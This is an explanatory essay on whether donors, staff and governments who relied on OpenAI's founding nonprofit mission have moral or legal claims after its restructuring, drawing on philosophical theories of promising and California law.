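# Reliance by donors, employees and governments on AI labs' founding missions

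## What OpenAI promised at its founding and what others gave in return

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that they said would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free of any need to make money. Donors funded it, researchers joined it, and the US government exempted it from tax. Ten years later, OpenAI had become a for-profit company with outside investors. The original charity, now named the OpenAI Foundation, still controls that company and owns about a quarter of its stock, according to Ebrahim (2026), a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University.

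In law and philosophy, reliance means acting, or giving something up, because you believe what someone else has said they will do. Some of the people who helped OpenAI in its early years say that they relied on its founding mission and that the later changes wronged them. Whether they are right depends on whether OpenAI broke a promise and, separately, whether the person complaining is entitled to do so. A donor may be unable to enforce a promise that OpenAI broke, or may have the right to sue but find that OpenAI promised less than he remembers.

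Other AI labs have declared public purposes too, but OpenAI's case is much better documented, largely because of a lawsuit. Musk, once among its largest donors, sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in August 2024, and the case, *Musk v. Altman*, made years of private emails and notes public.

The founders set OpenAI up as a nonprofit corporation, which has no shareholders or other owners. Such a corporation may earn money and pay salaries, but it must spend any surplus on its stated purpose. If the tax authorities accept it as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, it is generally exempt from federal income tax and its donors can deduct their gifts. Because it has no shareholders to oversee the directors, that job falls mainly to the state attorney general, who acts for the public.

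### What the founding documents committed OpenAI to

A person reading OpenAI's early statements could have relied on its purpose (what the lab is for), its structure (who controls it and who profits) or its openness (whether it shares its technology). OpenAI committed to some of these much more firmly than others and revised them at different times.

OpenAI's promises appear mainly in four texts. The founders filed a certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. This document legally creates a corporation and limits what its directors may do. Three days later they published an announcement on OpenAI's website, which was not a legal document but was the text that donors and job applicants were likely to read. In spring 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a statement of the principles it meant to follow in pursuing its mission. In April 2020 it amended the certificate.

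OpenAI described its purpose in strong language from the start, and the language grew stronger. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". The certificate of incorporation, reproduced in full in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, is plainer. It gives the corporation the specific purpose of funding research, development and distribution of AI technology. It never mentions humanity, but it states flatly that the technology "will benefit the public".

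In its Charter, OpenAI defined its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "benefits all of humanity". By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It added that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the legal term for a duty to put another's interests first. Two years later, in April 2020, OpenAI made this mission the specific purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation, according to its court filing that quotes both versions of the certificate (OpenAI, 2025).

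It is hard to prove that a lab has broken a commitment this broad. A lab can claim to benefit humanity whether it sells its models or gives them away. The Charter has one passage that is concrete enough to test. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it, but it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

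OpenAI also described its purpose in its annual tax returns, which require charities to give a short mission statement. The programmer Simon Willison extracted the entries for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026). The words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" stayed on the form through 2023, by which time OpenAI's for-profit arm had taken in billions of dollars from Microsoft. The 2024 entry cut the description to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, with no line on financial return and no mention of safety. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words and approach "changed to serve the same goal". That explanation is defensible for the broadest purpose but less convincing for the financial clause, which described the conditions under which OpenAI would pursue its goal and might have mattered just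 as much to a donor.

The announcement and the certificate differ most on structure. In the announcement, the founders described OpenAI as a nonprofit but did not promise that it would remain one. They did make the nonprofit form part of their appeal, arguing that OpenAI could better focus on a positive human impact because its research was free of financial obligations. They wrote that "we believe the goal and the structure are right" and hoped that this would matter most to "the best in the field". A researcher considering an offer in 2015 could reasonably have taken the nonprofit form as one of the terms.

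The certificate contains the firmest wording in any of these texts. It says the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its stated purposes. No part of its income or assets may ever benefit a director, an officer or any private person. If it closes, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose. These clauses have no qualifiers such as "seek to" or "when applicable". The amended certificate kept the clause on private gain. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, the founding text of a campaign against the later restructuring, quotes that clause against OpenAI.

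These clauses bind the nonprofit's property, but none prevents the nonprofit from owning or controlling a for-profit company. The certificate could also be amended. Under OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016, the corporation's members voted on any amendment, and the directors were the only members, so donors and staff had no say. The people who made the commitments could therefore rewrite them, subject to charity law and the attorneys general who enforce it.

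The Charter contains no promise about corporate form. In it, OpenAI warned that it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. Someone who joined in late 2018 because of the Charter could point to a strong statement of purpose but very little about corporate structure.

OpenAI has since treated its structure as a means it was always free to change. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described nearly a decade of "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". The founding announcement partly supports this view, since it did not promise permanence. But the founders presented the goal and the structure together, as two things they had got right, and the certificate restricted the charity's assets in terms that allow little change.

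Openness was the loosest of the three commitments, despite OpenAI's name. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work, but it did not require them to. The only unhedged promise about openness was that OpenAI's patents, "if any", would "be shared with the world". The 2015 certificate put the commitment to openness in legal form but made it weaker, stating that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". To open source software is to publish its code so that anyone can inspect, use and change it. "Seek to" promises an effort but not a result, and "when applicable" does not specify who decides when the clause applies or by what test.

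Press coverage described a firmer promise. On the day of the announcement, Higginbotham (2015) reported in Fortune, in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had a similar impression. When Altman shared plans for a commercial venture with Microsoft in March 2018, Scott wondered in an internal email whether the big donors knew. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build a closed, for-profit business on it. The email appears in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's case. Scott's email is good evidence of how an informed outsider understood the project, but it does not strengthen the certificate's wording.

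The founding announcement, as it now appears on OpenAI's website, expresses the belief that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as possible". The original wording was "as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it on the day of the announcement, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. Anyone who judges OpenAI's conduct by the current page therefore credits it with a slightly larger promise than it made.

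From 2018 OpenAI publicly narrowed the commitment. Its tax return for that year no longer included a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". In the Charter, OpenAI said that it still published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In April 2020 it removed the words "open source" from the certificate, which now states that the corporation "will seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit when applicable. A company that sells access to a model and keeps the code secret can say that it distributes the technology, but not that it has open sourced it.

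Under its July 2019 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI granted an exclusive licence to commercialize one of its models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. OpenAI's old certificate, which included an open source clause, remained in force for another nine months.

Any claim of reliance therefore depends partly on when the person gave money or joined. A donor in 2016 could rely on the announcement and the first certificate of incorporation. A recruit in late 2018 could also have read in the Charter that OpenAI would publish less. Musk made his last payment in September 2020, five months after OpenAI removed the open source clause.

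### What donors, staff and governments gave

| Who | What they gave | When |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | About $133.2 million, of which about $38 million came from Musk | 2016 to 2020 |
| Staff | Their work, and any higher pay they passed up elsewhere | From 2015 |
| Governments | Tax exemption, deductions for donors, and a measure of official trust | From 2015 |

The donors' total comes from OpenAI's tax filings, as OpenAI reported them to the court. It is far below the $1 billion that the founders said their backers had committed in 2015, although they also said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk's share included $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. He kept paying the rent after he left the board in February 2018. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial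 Commitment to OpenAI* reported that when the case came to trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed him on how much he had actually contributed.

Musk's money reached OpenAI through intermediaries, and whether it created an enforceable trust is legally contested. The bylaws did not favour donors who wanted to place conditions on their contributions, because OpenAI kept "complete control and discretion" over what it received unless the board resolved otherwise.

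The staff's contribution is harder to add up, because no filings record the salaries they might have earned elsewhere. The founders used the mission to recruit, and according to ProMarket, former employees later told the court that the nonprofit had committed itself to its purpose in order to attract and keep the best researchers. The financial sacrifice was probably greatest for those who joined before March 2019. After that date OpenAI could offer employees something close to start-up equity, so later recruits might have believed in the mission and also made a lot of money.

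On 3 November 2016 the Internal Revenue Service recognized OpenAI as a public charity, effective from the day of its incorporation, and confirmed that donors could deduct their gifts. In 2017 OpenAI told California's charity registry that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) introduced OpenAI to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives as a nonprofit working for the benefit of all humanity, and closed by offering the new Charter. Trust of that kind is hard to measure, but the tax exemption comes with legal conditions. OpenAI acknowledged them in a later filing, where it told the tax authorities that it kept control of its for-profit partnership to protect its exempt status.

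Microsoft, by contrast, gave OpenAI discounted computing power in 2016 in return for being named as a sponsor. Its large payments from 2019 onward were investments, made under negotiated contracts and in the hope of profit.

### How the structure changed between 2019 and 2025

By 2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would take more money than donations could supply. After Musk left, they created OpenAI LP, which they called a "capped-profit" company. The term is OpenAI's own, and no statute defines it. Legally, OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which investors put up money and a general partner, here the nonprofit, runs the business. Contracts capped how much each investor could take out, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019), so a $10 million stake could return at most $1 billion.

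OpenAI's promises about the new company's structure were more detailed than those of 2015. The nonprofit's board would control the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that the Charter came first, even at the cost of their returns. An investment agreement, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), opens with a warning that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* again presented the cap, and the nonprofit's power to override commercial interests, as safeguards for the public.

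OpenAI also wrote in its 2019 announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", while declaring itself committed to the mission "legally and personally". Readers could rely on the purpose but had notice that the structure might change again. The cap on investors' returns was also looser than it sounded. According to the ruling on FindLaw, those returns had to pass a total "north of $250 billion" before any residual reached the nonprofit. OpenAI moved all of the nonprofit's employees, and substantially all of the intellectual property it had developed, into the new company. The nonprofit kept control and a distant claim on profits.

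A public benefit corporation, an established type of for-profit company, replaced the capped-profit company. It has ordinary shareholders and no limit on their returns, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. In *Our structure*, OpenAI stresses that such a corporation, unlike a conventional one, has to advance its mission. Not For Private Gain stresses that, unless the corporation's certificate provides otherwise, its directors have no duty to put the mission above everything else, whereas OpenAI's earlier operating agreement required this. Both descriptions are accurate, and the priority directors must give the mission depends on the certificate.

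The main steps were these:

- **March 2019:** OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company.
- **July 2019:** Microsoft invests $1 billion, with rights to profits of up to $20 billion.
- **March 2021:** Microsoft invests another $2 billion, and can take out up to $12 billion on it.
- **January 2023:** Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion in a successor vehicle, OpenAI Global, LLC. Its limit starts at $60 billion and rises by 20 percent a year from January 2025.
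- **Late 2024:** OpenAI raises $6.6 billion from several investors. Ebrahim notes the catch: the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional for-profit business without caps.
- **December 2024:** OpenAI proposes a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.
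- **May 2025:** OpenAI retreats. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit would keep control after all, following discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI signs a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) on the 27th and completes the restructuring on the 28th. The nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation, and the business becomes OpenAI Group PBC.

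As a condition of the 2024 investment, OpenAI made investors a promise about its structure that ran counter to its earlier assurances and carried a penalty of billions of dollars if OpenAI failed to deliver. No donor or early employee is known to have had anything comparable. The investors got their uncapped shares. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,500 times what all the donors gave between 2016 and 2020.

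## How relying on someone's word can give a moral claim

For donors and early employees without a contract like the investors', any moral claim depends on why a person's word is binding. Philosophers give two main answers. One is that breaking your word lets down someone you encouraged to count on you. The other is that a promise gives someone else the right to decide what you will do, whether or not they counted on it. The two answers give the same result for most promises, but different results for donors who doubted what they heard and people who read it on a website.

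### Inviting someone to rely on you

MacCormick and Raz (1972) took opposite sides on the reliance view in *Voluntary Obligations and Normative Powers*. Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher, defended it. He argued that a host relies on a guest by cooking dinner for him, not merely by expecting him.

MacCormick's main example involves no words. A swimmer, Jones, is about to be cut off by the tide below a cliff, though he might still reach the path if he runs. Macdonald, who is walking along the top with a climbing rope, lowers it to him. Jones waits for the rope, loses his chance to run, and starts to climb. Macdonald must now hold on, even if nobody in his society has a custom about ropes, because letting go would turn his offer of help into a cause of Jones's death. MacCormick thought Macdonald would have to hold on even if he could save two other people by leaving.

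MacCormick drew from cases like this the general principle that if you intentionally or knowingly lead someone to rely on you in a way that could harm them, you must not then let them down. He treated promising as the clearest way of leading someone to rely on you, and some of his examples came from the legal rule of estoppel. Reliance alone is not enough. Suppose a student applies to a university to work with Dr Jekyll, who then moves elsewhere. The student relied on Jekyll and lost by it, but Jekyll owes him nothing if he neither encouraged the student nor knew of his plans.

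The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon kept the idea of an invited expectation but dropped the requirement that anyone act on it. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, describes Scanlon's case of the guilty secret. A man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him, and you do. He would have done nothing differently if you had refused, so he has not relied on you in MacCormick's sense. Yet you would wrong him by telling the story, because he wanted to be sure of your silence and you gave him that assurance.

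Scanlon's Principle F sets out when giving such an assurance creates a duty. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, quotes it in full from Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. It has six conditions:

1. The speaker voluntarily and intentionally leads the hearer to expect that the speaker will do something, unless the hearer consents to its not being done.
2. The speaker knows that the hearer wants to be assured of this.
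3. The speaker acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to think that he has given it.
4. The hearer knows that the speaker has these beliefs and intentions.
5. The speaker intends the hearer to know this, and knows that the hearer does.
6. The hearer knows that the speaker has this knowledge and intention.

If all six conditions hold, the speaker must do the thing unless the hearer releases him or he has some special justification for not doing it. The last three conditions ensure that the speaker and hearer both understand their exchange. An eavesdropper who hears the same words does not satisfy them.

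Scanlon's account also helps to explain who may complain. As van Roojen points out in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, a promise-breaker owes his apology to the person he made the promise to, and only that person can forgive him. David Hume and John Rawls traced the duty to keep promises to the useful social practice of promising, which a promise-breaker exploits or undermines, but that explanation alone would give everyone who upholds the practice much the same grievance. If the duty is instead owed to the person who received the promise, a member of the public may be right that a lab broke its word without being the person it wronged.

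### Whether the expectation can support itself

An old objection to Scanlon's account is that it is circular. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace pressed it in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003), and van Roojen quotes their argument step by step. Suppose that a lab promises a donor that it will remain a nonprofit. Principle F can give her confidence only if the lab already has a duty under that principle, but the lab has that duty only if she already expects it to keep the promise. Her confidence must therefore first come from somewhere else.

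Kolodny and Wallace thought the donor's initial reason to believe the lab came from the social practice of promising, which Scanlon had tried to do without. People generally keep their promises, and they have a duty not to exploit a practice that benefits everyone. Once the donor has that initial reason, Principle F can explain why the lab owes it to her in particular to keep its promise.

Van Roojen defends Scanlon by replying that Principle F does not require one condition to come before another in time, so the expectation and the duty can arise together. He thinks the real worry is whether the hearer has the right kind of reason for her belief, rather than believing it because it would suit her. He also argues that the objectors face a similar problem, because if promises bind only when a practice of keeping them already exists, the people who started that practice must have felt bound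 when they were not.

The puzzle is less serious for a donor than for a theorist, because a donor may have other reasons to trust the lab. She may have read its certificate of incorporation, looked at its record, or noticed that charities usually stick to their purposes. None of these reasons assumes that the promise is binding. The puzzle is most serious for a donor who had only the speaker's word to rely on.

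### Giving someone else the right to decide

Joseph Raz, MacCormick's opponent in the 1972 debate, offered two counterexamples. In the first, Harry invites reliance without promising. He tells John that he will almost certainly offer him a lift tomorrow and that John would be wise to count on it, but adds that this is only advice, not a promise. In the second, Colin makes a promise but discourages reliance on it. He promises David a million pounds on David's twenty-first birthday, but begs him to behave until then as if no promise had been made, because he fears ruining David's character. Raz concluded that a promise binds because it is valuable for people to be able to bind themselves and give others rights over them, and that reliance often follows from a promise but is not the source of the duty.

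In *A simple theory of promising*, the philosopher David Owens (2006) argues that promises serve our interest in having authority over what others do. He imagines a man who tells the organizer of an anti-war march that he will probably come and that she should keep him a seat on the coach. If he changes his mind, he must warn her, but he need not march. Had he promised to come, a warning would not have been enough. Her interest in knowing whether he will come is the same in both cases, so Owens argues that this interest cannot explain the difference. Authority can. If you promise me a lift, I decide whether you must drive me, even if I doubt that you will turn up.

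Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, explains why people might want this authority. Two friends plan to move to the same city. One wants this badly, but her friend has good alternatives and may change his mind. Unless he can promise, she has to keep persuading him, offer him favours, or protect herself by giving up the plan. His promise lets her stop, because it transfers the decision to her. Shiffrin writes about close relationships, but a donor who pays in advance is similarly vulnerable, because the lab can still change its plans once it has her money.

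Lewinsohn attacks Principle F more directly with an example. Jacob's father fears that his son will enlist in a war. Jacob reassures him by giving sincere reasons against it: he thinks the war is being fought badly, he has shin splints, and he has plans with a girlfriend. Later those reasons no longer hold, and he enlists. Jacob appears to have met every condition of Principle F, but he gave his father no commitment and, Lewinsohn argues, owed him none. OpenAI's founding announcement resembles Jacob's speech because the founders gave their reasons for choosing a nonprofit but did not promise to keep it one.

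Raz allowed that people can incur duties by leading others to rely on them, but he denied that these duties explain promising. A donor may therefore complain that the lab broke its promise to her, that it led her to act in a way that left her worse off, or both.

### A test for claims based on reliance

The complaint about loss can be broken into six conditions:

1. The speaker gave an assurance about what they would do.
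2. The speaker meant the hearer to act on it, or expected that they would.
3. The hearer did act on it.
4. It was reasonable to do so.
5. The hearer lost by it when the speaker did otherwise.
6. The hearer did not release the speaker.

None of these philosophers proposes exactly this list. Most of it follows MacCormick, but the release comes from Scanlon's clause about consent. The fourth condition concerns whether the hearer had good grounds for her confidence, which is what the dispute over circularity was about.

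Ellen, an invented donor, has $100,000 to give in 2016 and is choosing between a children's hospital and a new AI lab. She asks the lab's director whether it might one day turn into a business. With his board's approval, he gives her his word that it will stay a nonprofit, and she sends the money to the lab. Eight years later, the lab becomes a company owned by shareholders without asking her. Ellen meets all six conditions, and both the reliance and the authority views support her claim.

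Suppose the director had written only that he expected the lab to stay a nonprofit but could not promise it. MacCormick's principle would apparently still bind the lab, since the director knowingly encouraged Ellen to give. Raz raised this difficulty with the example of Harry's lift. Scanlon's view seems better here. In a passage that Owens quotes, Scanlon accepts that a speaker who says he is not promising has given a warning, so Principle F does not apply. The director would still have had to be sincere, to have reasonable grounds for his forecast, and to tell Ellen if it changed.

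If the director had sent the letter to a friend of Ellen's, who happened to show it to her, Ellen would be in roughly the position of Dr Jekyll's student. The lab would have broken a promise to the friend rather than to her. Her claim would be stronger if the director knew that donors passed such letters around, because MacCormick's principle covers reliance that a speaker knowingly brings about as well as reliance he intends.

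If Ellen posted her cheque the day before the letter came, she has a promise but did nothing because of it. MacCormick held that the promise exists as soon as she understands it, and that what she does afterwards affects only how serious a breach would be. Cancelling dinner, for example, is worse when the meal is half cooked. Raz replied that a principle against disappointing reliance cannot explain why a promise binds when nobody has relied on it. Raz seems right. Ellen fails the test, but she can still say that the lab broke its promise to her.

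Reasonableness is often the hardest condition to judge. Suppose Ellen had read an interview, a week before she donated, in which the director said the lab would probably need investors. A careful donor would have asked him which statement to believe. Her failure to check weakens any claim for her loss, since she could have avoided it. But it does not obviously cancel his promise, because he gave her his word when she had earlier asked him about this directly.

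A donor's loss is unusual because she never expected to get the money back. Ellen lost the good that $100,000 would have done at the hospital. If the hospital would have wasted it, she lost little or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts two views of such a case. For reliance theorists such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, a broken promise wrongs someone only if it leaves them worse off. For Scanlon, the lab would have wronged Ellen even if she lost nothing, because it made her sure it would do something and then didn't do it.

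The lab could also have written to Ellen before the change to ask for her agreement. If she had agreed, knowing what the lab planned, she would have no claim under any of these theories. But she could not have agreed on behalf of other donors, and if the lab never asked her, her silence would not count as consent.

The test leaves out one likely defence, which is that the lab can do more good as a company than it could have done as a nonprofit. But Macdonald may not drop the rope merely because he has found something better to do, and Raz held that a promise binds for reasons that do not depend on the merits of the promised act. Otherwise a promise would be worth no more than a report of someone's current plans. Scanlon allows exceptions, which according to Lewinsohn include emergencies and promises to do something immoral. A lab might appeal to the emergency exception if it could not have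 survived as a nonprofit, but not if it merely expected to grow faster as a company.

### The donor who never believed it

Ellen's brother Tom received the same promise from the director. He thought the director was sincere but naive, and he expected the lab to abandon its mission for profit within five years, but he gave money because he liked its research. When the lab converts, does Tom have a complaint?

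Someone who did not act on an assurance has no claim based on reliance. If he also never expected it to be kept, Principle F does not give him a claim either. Scanlon considered a similar case, in which a friend who never repays his debts asks for another loan and sincerely promises to return it. The lender does not believe him. Scanlon thought the friend should still repay, but out of gratitude and not because of the promise.

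Shiffrin finds this unconvincing. The lender made a loan, not a gift, and she thinks the friend owes the money simply because he promised it. If a promise were binding only when someone believed it, people with a bad record could never bind themselves, and so could never show that they had reformed. In *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, Encarnacion (2024) defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity but agrees that his theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises, and so modifies it.

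Shiffrin's argument is stronger, because it would be strange if a lab could escape its promises by becoming known for breaking them. But Tom's complaint is narrower than Ellen's. He can say that the lab broke its word to him and owes him an apology or what it promised, but not that it misled him or should compensate him for a loss from trusting it, since he suffered none.

### Statements addressed to everyone

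Many people who helped OpenAI had read its founding announcement or Charter but had no letter from a director. Suppose that Ellen, too, had never contacted anyone at the lab, and had donated after reading on its website that it would remain a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity.

Ellen may have a good claim on MacCormick's view. A lab that publishes such a statement while raising money knows that some readers will probably give because of it, and it does not need to know their names. Principle F fits her case less well, because the lab does not know that Ellen in particular wants to be assured, and they lack the mutual knowledge that the later conditions require. One could adapt the principle to donors as a group, but the adaptation would need its own defence.

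Authority views are stricter still, because they hold that a promise must give somebody in particular the right to insist on it. Stephen Darwall, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that promises are "always to some person or persons", who must be free to refuse them. Humanity as a whole can neither accept a promise nor release anyone from it. Raz's discussion of private vows suggests that a lab's dedication to humanity could instead be like a vow, which can bind the person who makes it but, unlike a promise, gives nobody else a claim. If so, the lab may do wrong by abandoning that dedication without wronging any donor in particular.

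Owens argues that anyone who makes assertions about matters important to others takes on duties of care, even unintentionally. A man who tells wild stories to a sceptical audience wrongs more credulous people who overhear him, if he should have realized they would overhear. A lab that publishes its plans should therefore mean what it publishes, have grounds for it, and correct it when the plans change, but it does not have to carry out the plans.

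A public statement can also become part of a personal promise, for example if the director sends Ellen a link to the announcement and writes that this is what her money will pay for. Recruiters can do the same with job candidates, so what each person was told in private matters as well as what was published.

### What the speaker then owes

Saying that someone has a claim does not settle what they can claim. The theories support four different duties.

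| Duty | What the lab must do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| To warn | Say that its plans have changed, early enough for people to adjust | It has led others to expect something, even by a forecast |
| To consult | Ask the people affected before deciding, and take their answers seriously | It needs their release, or cannot tell how the change will hurt them |
| To compensate | Make good what they lost by relying on it | They have relied, and a warning comes too late |
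| To perform | Do what it said, unless they release it | It made them a promise, or met the conditions of Principle F |

According to Pomona College, Scanlon proposes four principles about raising expectations, and only Principle F requires the speaker to do what the other person expects. The others allow the speaker to give a warning or pay for the loss instead. One of them, Principle M, covers outright manipulation. Its wording, reproduced in *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010), forbids getting someone to act by leading them to expect a return that you do not intend to give, when you can foresee that they will suffer a significant loss. The wrong happens at the outset, and a later warning does not undo it.

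The duty to consult gets less attention in this literature, but it follows from the clause about consent, since a lab that needs Ellen's agreement has to ask for it. Asking does not satisfy the duty to perform, however. If Ellen refuses and the lab goes ahead, it has still broken its promise.

A warning helps only people who can still act on it. A researcher weighing an offer from OpenAI in 2019 could consider the Charter's passage on publishing less. A donor whose gift OpenAI had already spent could only stop giving. Jones is in a similar position once he is halfway up the cliff. A warning from Macdonald that he is about to let go of the rope would not be enough, because Jones needs him to keep holding it.

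## Legal claims that protect people who relied on a promise

A court will not enforce every promise that a person ought to keep. American law enforces promises mainly through contracts, and a contract requires an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something in return for what the other offers. A donor usually asks for nothing back, so she may have a promise from a charity but no contract with it. Several other claims might still help her. These are the main ones under California law, which the court applied to these claims in Musk's case:

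| Claim | Who can sue | What they must prove | Time to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who relied on a promise | A clear promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance, and a resulting loss | Generally four years if the promise was written, two if it was oral |
| Promissory fraud | Someone whom a false promise deceived | A promise the speaker did not mean to keep, justified reliance, and a resulting loss | Three years from discovery |
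| Constructive fraud | Someone to whom the other party owed a special duty of loyalty or trust | A breach of that duty, reliance, and a resulting loss | Three years from discovery |
| Unjust enrichment | Someone who provided a benefit | That the recipient unjustly kept the benefit at their expense | Two years from discovery |
| Breach of charitable trust | The attorney general and, as the judge held in Musk's case, the donor who created the trust | A gift for a specific charitable purpose, and a breach of its terms | Three years from discovery |

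### Promissory estoppel

Promissory estoppel can make a promise binding without a contract. Its best-known formulation is section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Under section 90(1), a promise is binding if the person making it should reasonably have expected it to make someone act or hold back, if it did, and if only enforcement can avoid injustice. California courts also require the promise to be clear and the reliance reasonable. In *Drennan v. Star Paving* (1958), the California Supreme Court held a paving company to a mistaken bid because a contractor had relied on it to calculate his own bid for a school.

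Section 90 closely resembles MacCormick's principle about leading others to rely on you, and also covers reliance by a third person if the speaker should have expected it. If Ellen had seen the lab director's letter only because a friend passed it on, her claim would depend on whether the director should have foreseen that.

In the original example, where he answered Ellen directly, she has a strong claim and does not have to show that he was dishonest. Her remedy is less certain, because section 90 allows a court to limit it "as justice requires". A judge might order the lab to return her money but still let it become a company.

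OpenAI's donors would have more trouble showing that there was a promise at all, since the founding announcement did not commit OpenAI to remaining a nonprofit. In September 2017, when Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying, Altman replied, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" This reassuring reply describes Altman's attitude but makes no clear commitment about the future.

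Musk pleaded promissory estoppel in an earlier lawsuit, which he filed in California state court in February 2024 and withdrew that June. He left the claim out of the federal case, so neither court decided whether OpenAI's assurances met its requirements.

### Pledges to a charity

Section 90(2) makes an exception for charitable subscriptions, which are promises to give money to a charity. Such a promise can bind the donor even if the charity cannot prove that it acted in reliance on the promise. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell* (1974), when it held a telephone company to its pledge to a college.

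Not every state agrees. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), a dying man had orally promised a synagogue $25,000, and the synagogue had entered the money in its budget for a library. The highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce the promise, because it found neither an exchange nor enough reliance.

In courts that follow section 90(2), a backer who pledged a definite sum to OpenAI in 2015 might have owed the money even if OpenAI had made no plans to spend it. But OpenAI's announcement that its backers had together committed $1 billion would be difficult to enforce this way, because it did not say how much each had promised.

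Section 90(2) does not bind the charity in return, so Ellen would have to prove her reliance under section 90(1). Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control a nonprofit's decision to become a for-profit company. That fairly describes most gifts but is too broad as a rule, because a donor who gives money for a specific purpose may create a charitable trust. The trust binds the charity without a contract, and the donor does not have to prove reliance.

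For donors, the closest equivalent to section 90(2) is a charitable trust, but it is harder to obtain because it binds the charity only if the gift came with terms, while a pledge can bind a donor simply because she made it. This difference makes some sense, since charities plan around pledges and could hardly function if every donor could veto a change of plan. But this reasoning is less persuasive when the charity itself offered a specific assurance to obtain the gift.

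### Fraud

Promissory fraud requires a promise that was dishonest from the start. California courts reason that a person who makes a promise implies that he intends to keep it, so if he has no such intention, he has misrepresented a fact. Under the test in the January 2026 ruling on FindLaw, a claimant must prove five elements:

1. The speaker made a false representation, or concealed or failed to disclose something.
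2. He knew that it was false.
3. He intended to make the claimant rely on it.
4. The claimant did rely on it, and was justified in doing so.
5. The claimant suffered damage as a result.

The speaker's knowledge is often hard to prove because it concerns his private intentions at the time. Suppose Ellen's director meant what he wrote in 2016 and changed his mind in 2020. He broke his promise but did not commit fraud, so Ellen would have to use promissory estoppel. If he had already been planning the conversion when he wrote to her, she could bring both claims. Her brother Tom would have no fraud claim even then, because he never believed the promise.

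Musk's fraud claim raised the question of how definite a statement must be to support such a claim. OpenAI argued that Altman's enthusiasm merely expressed his feelings at the time, and that a promise too vague to enforce is also too vague to support a fraud claim. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, the federal judge, Gonzalez Rogers (2025), acknowledged that she had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made legally binding promises, but she let the fraud claim proceed. She did so again in January 2026, finding that the founders' assurances could count as representations of fact about keeping the nonprofit structure.

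Her conclusion seems right. A man who says he is enthusiastic about a plan while secretly preparing to abandon it has lied, even if he did not promise to carry it out. Fraud can therefore cover some assurances that are too vague for promissory estoppel, provided the claimant can prove what the speaker was really thinking.

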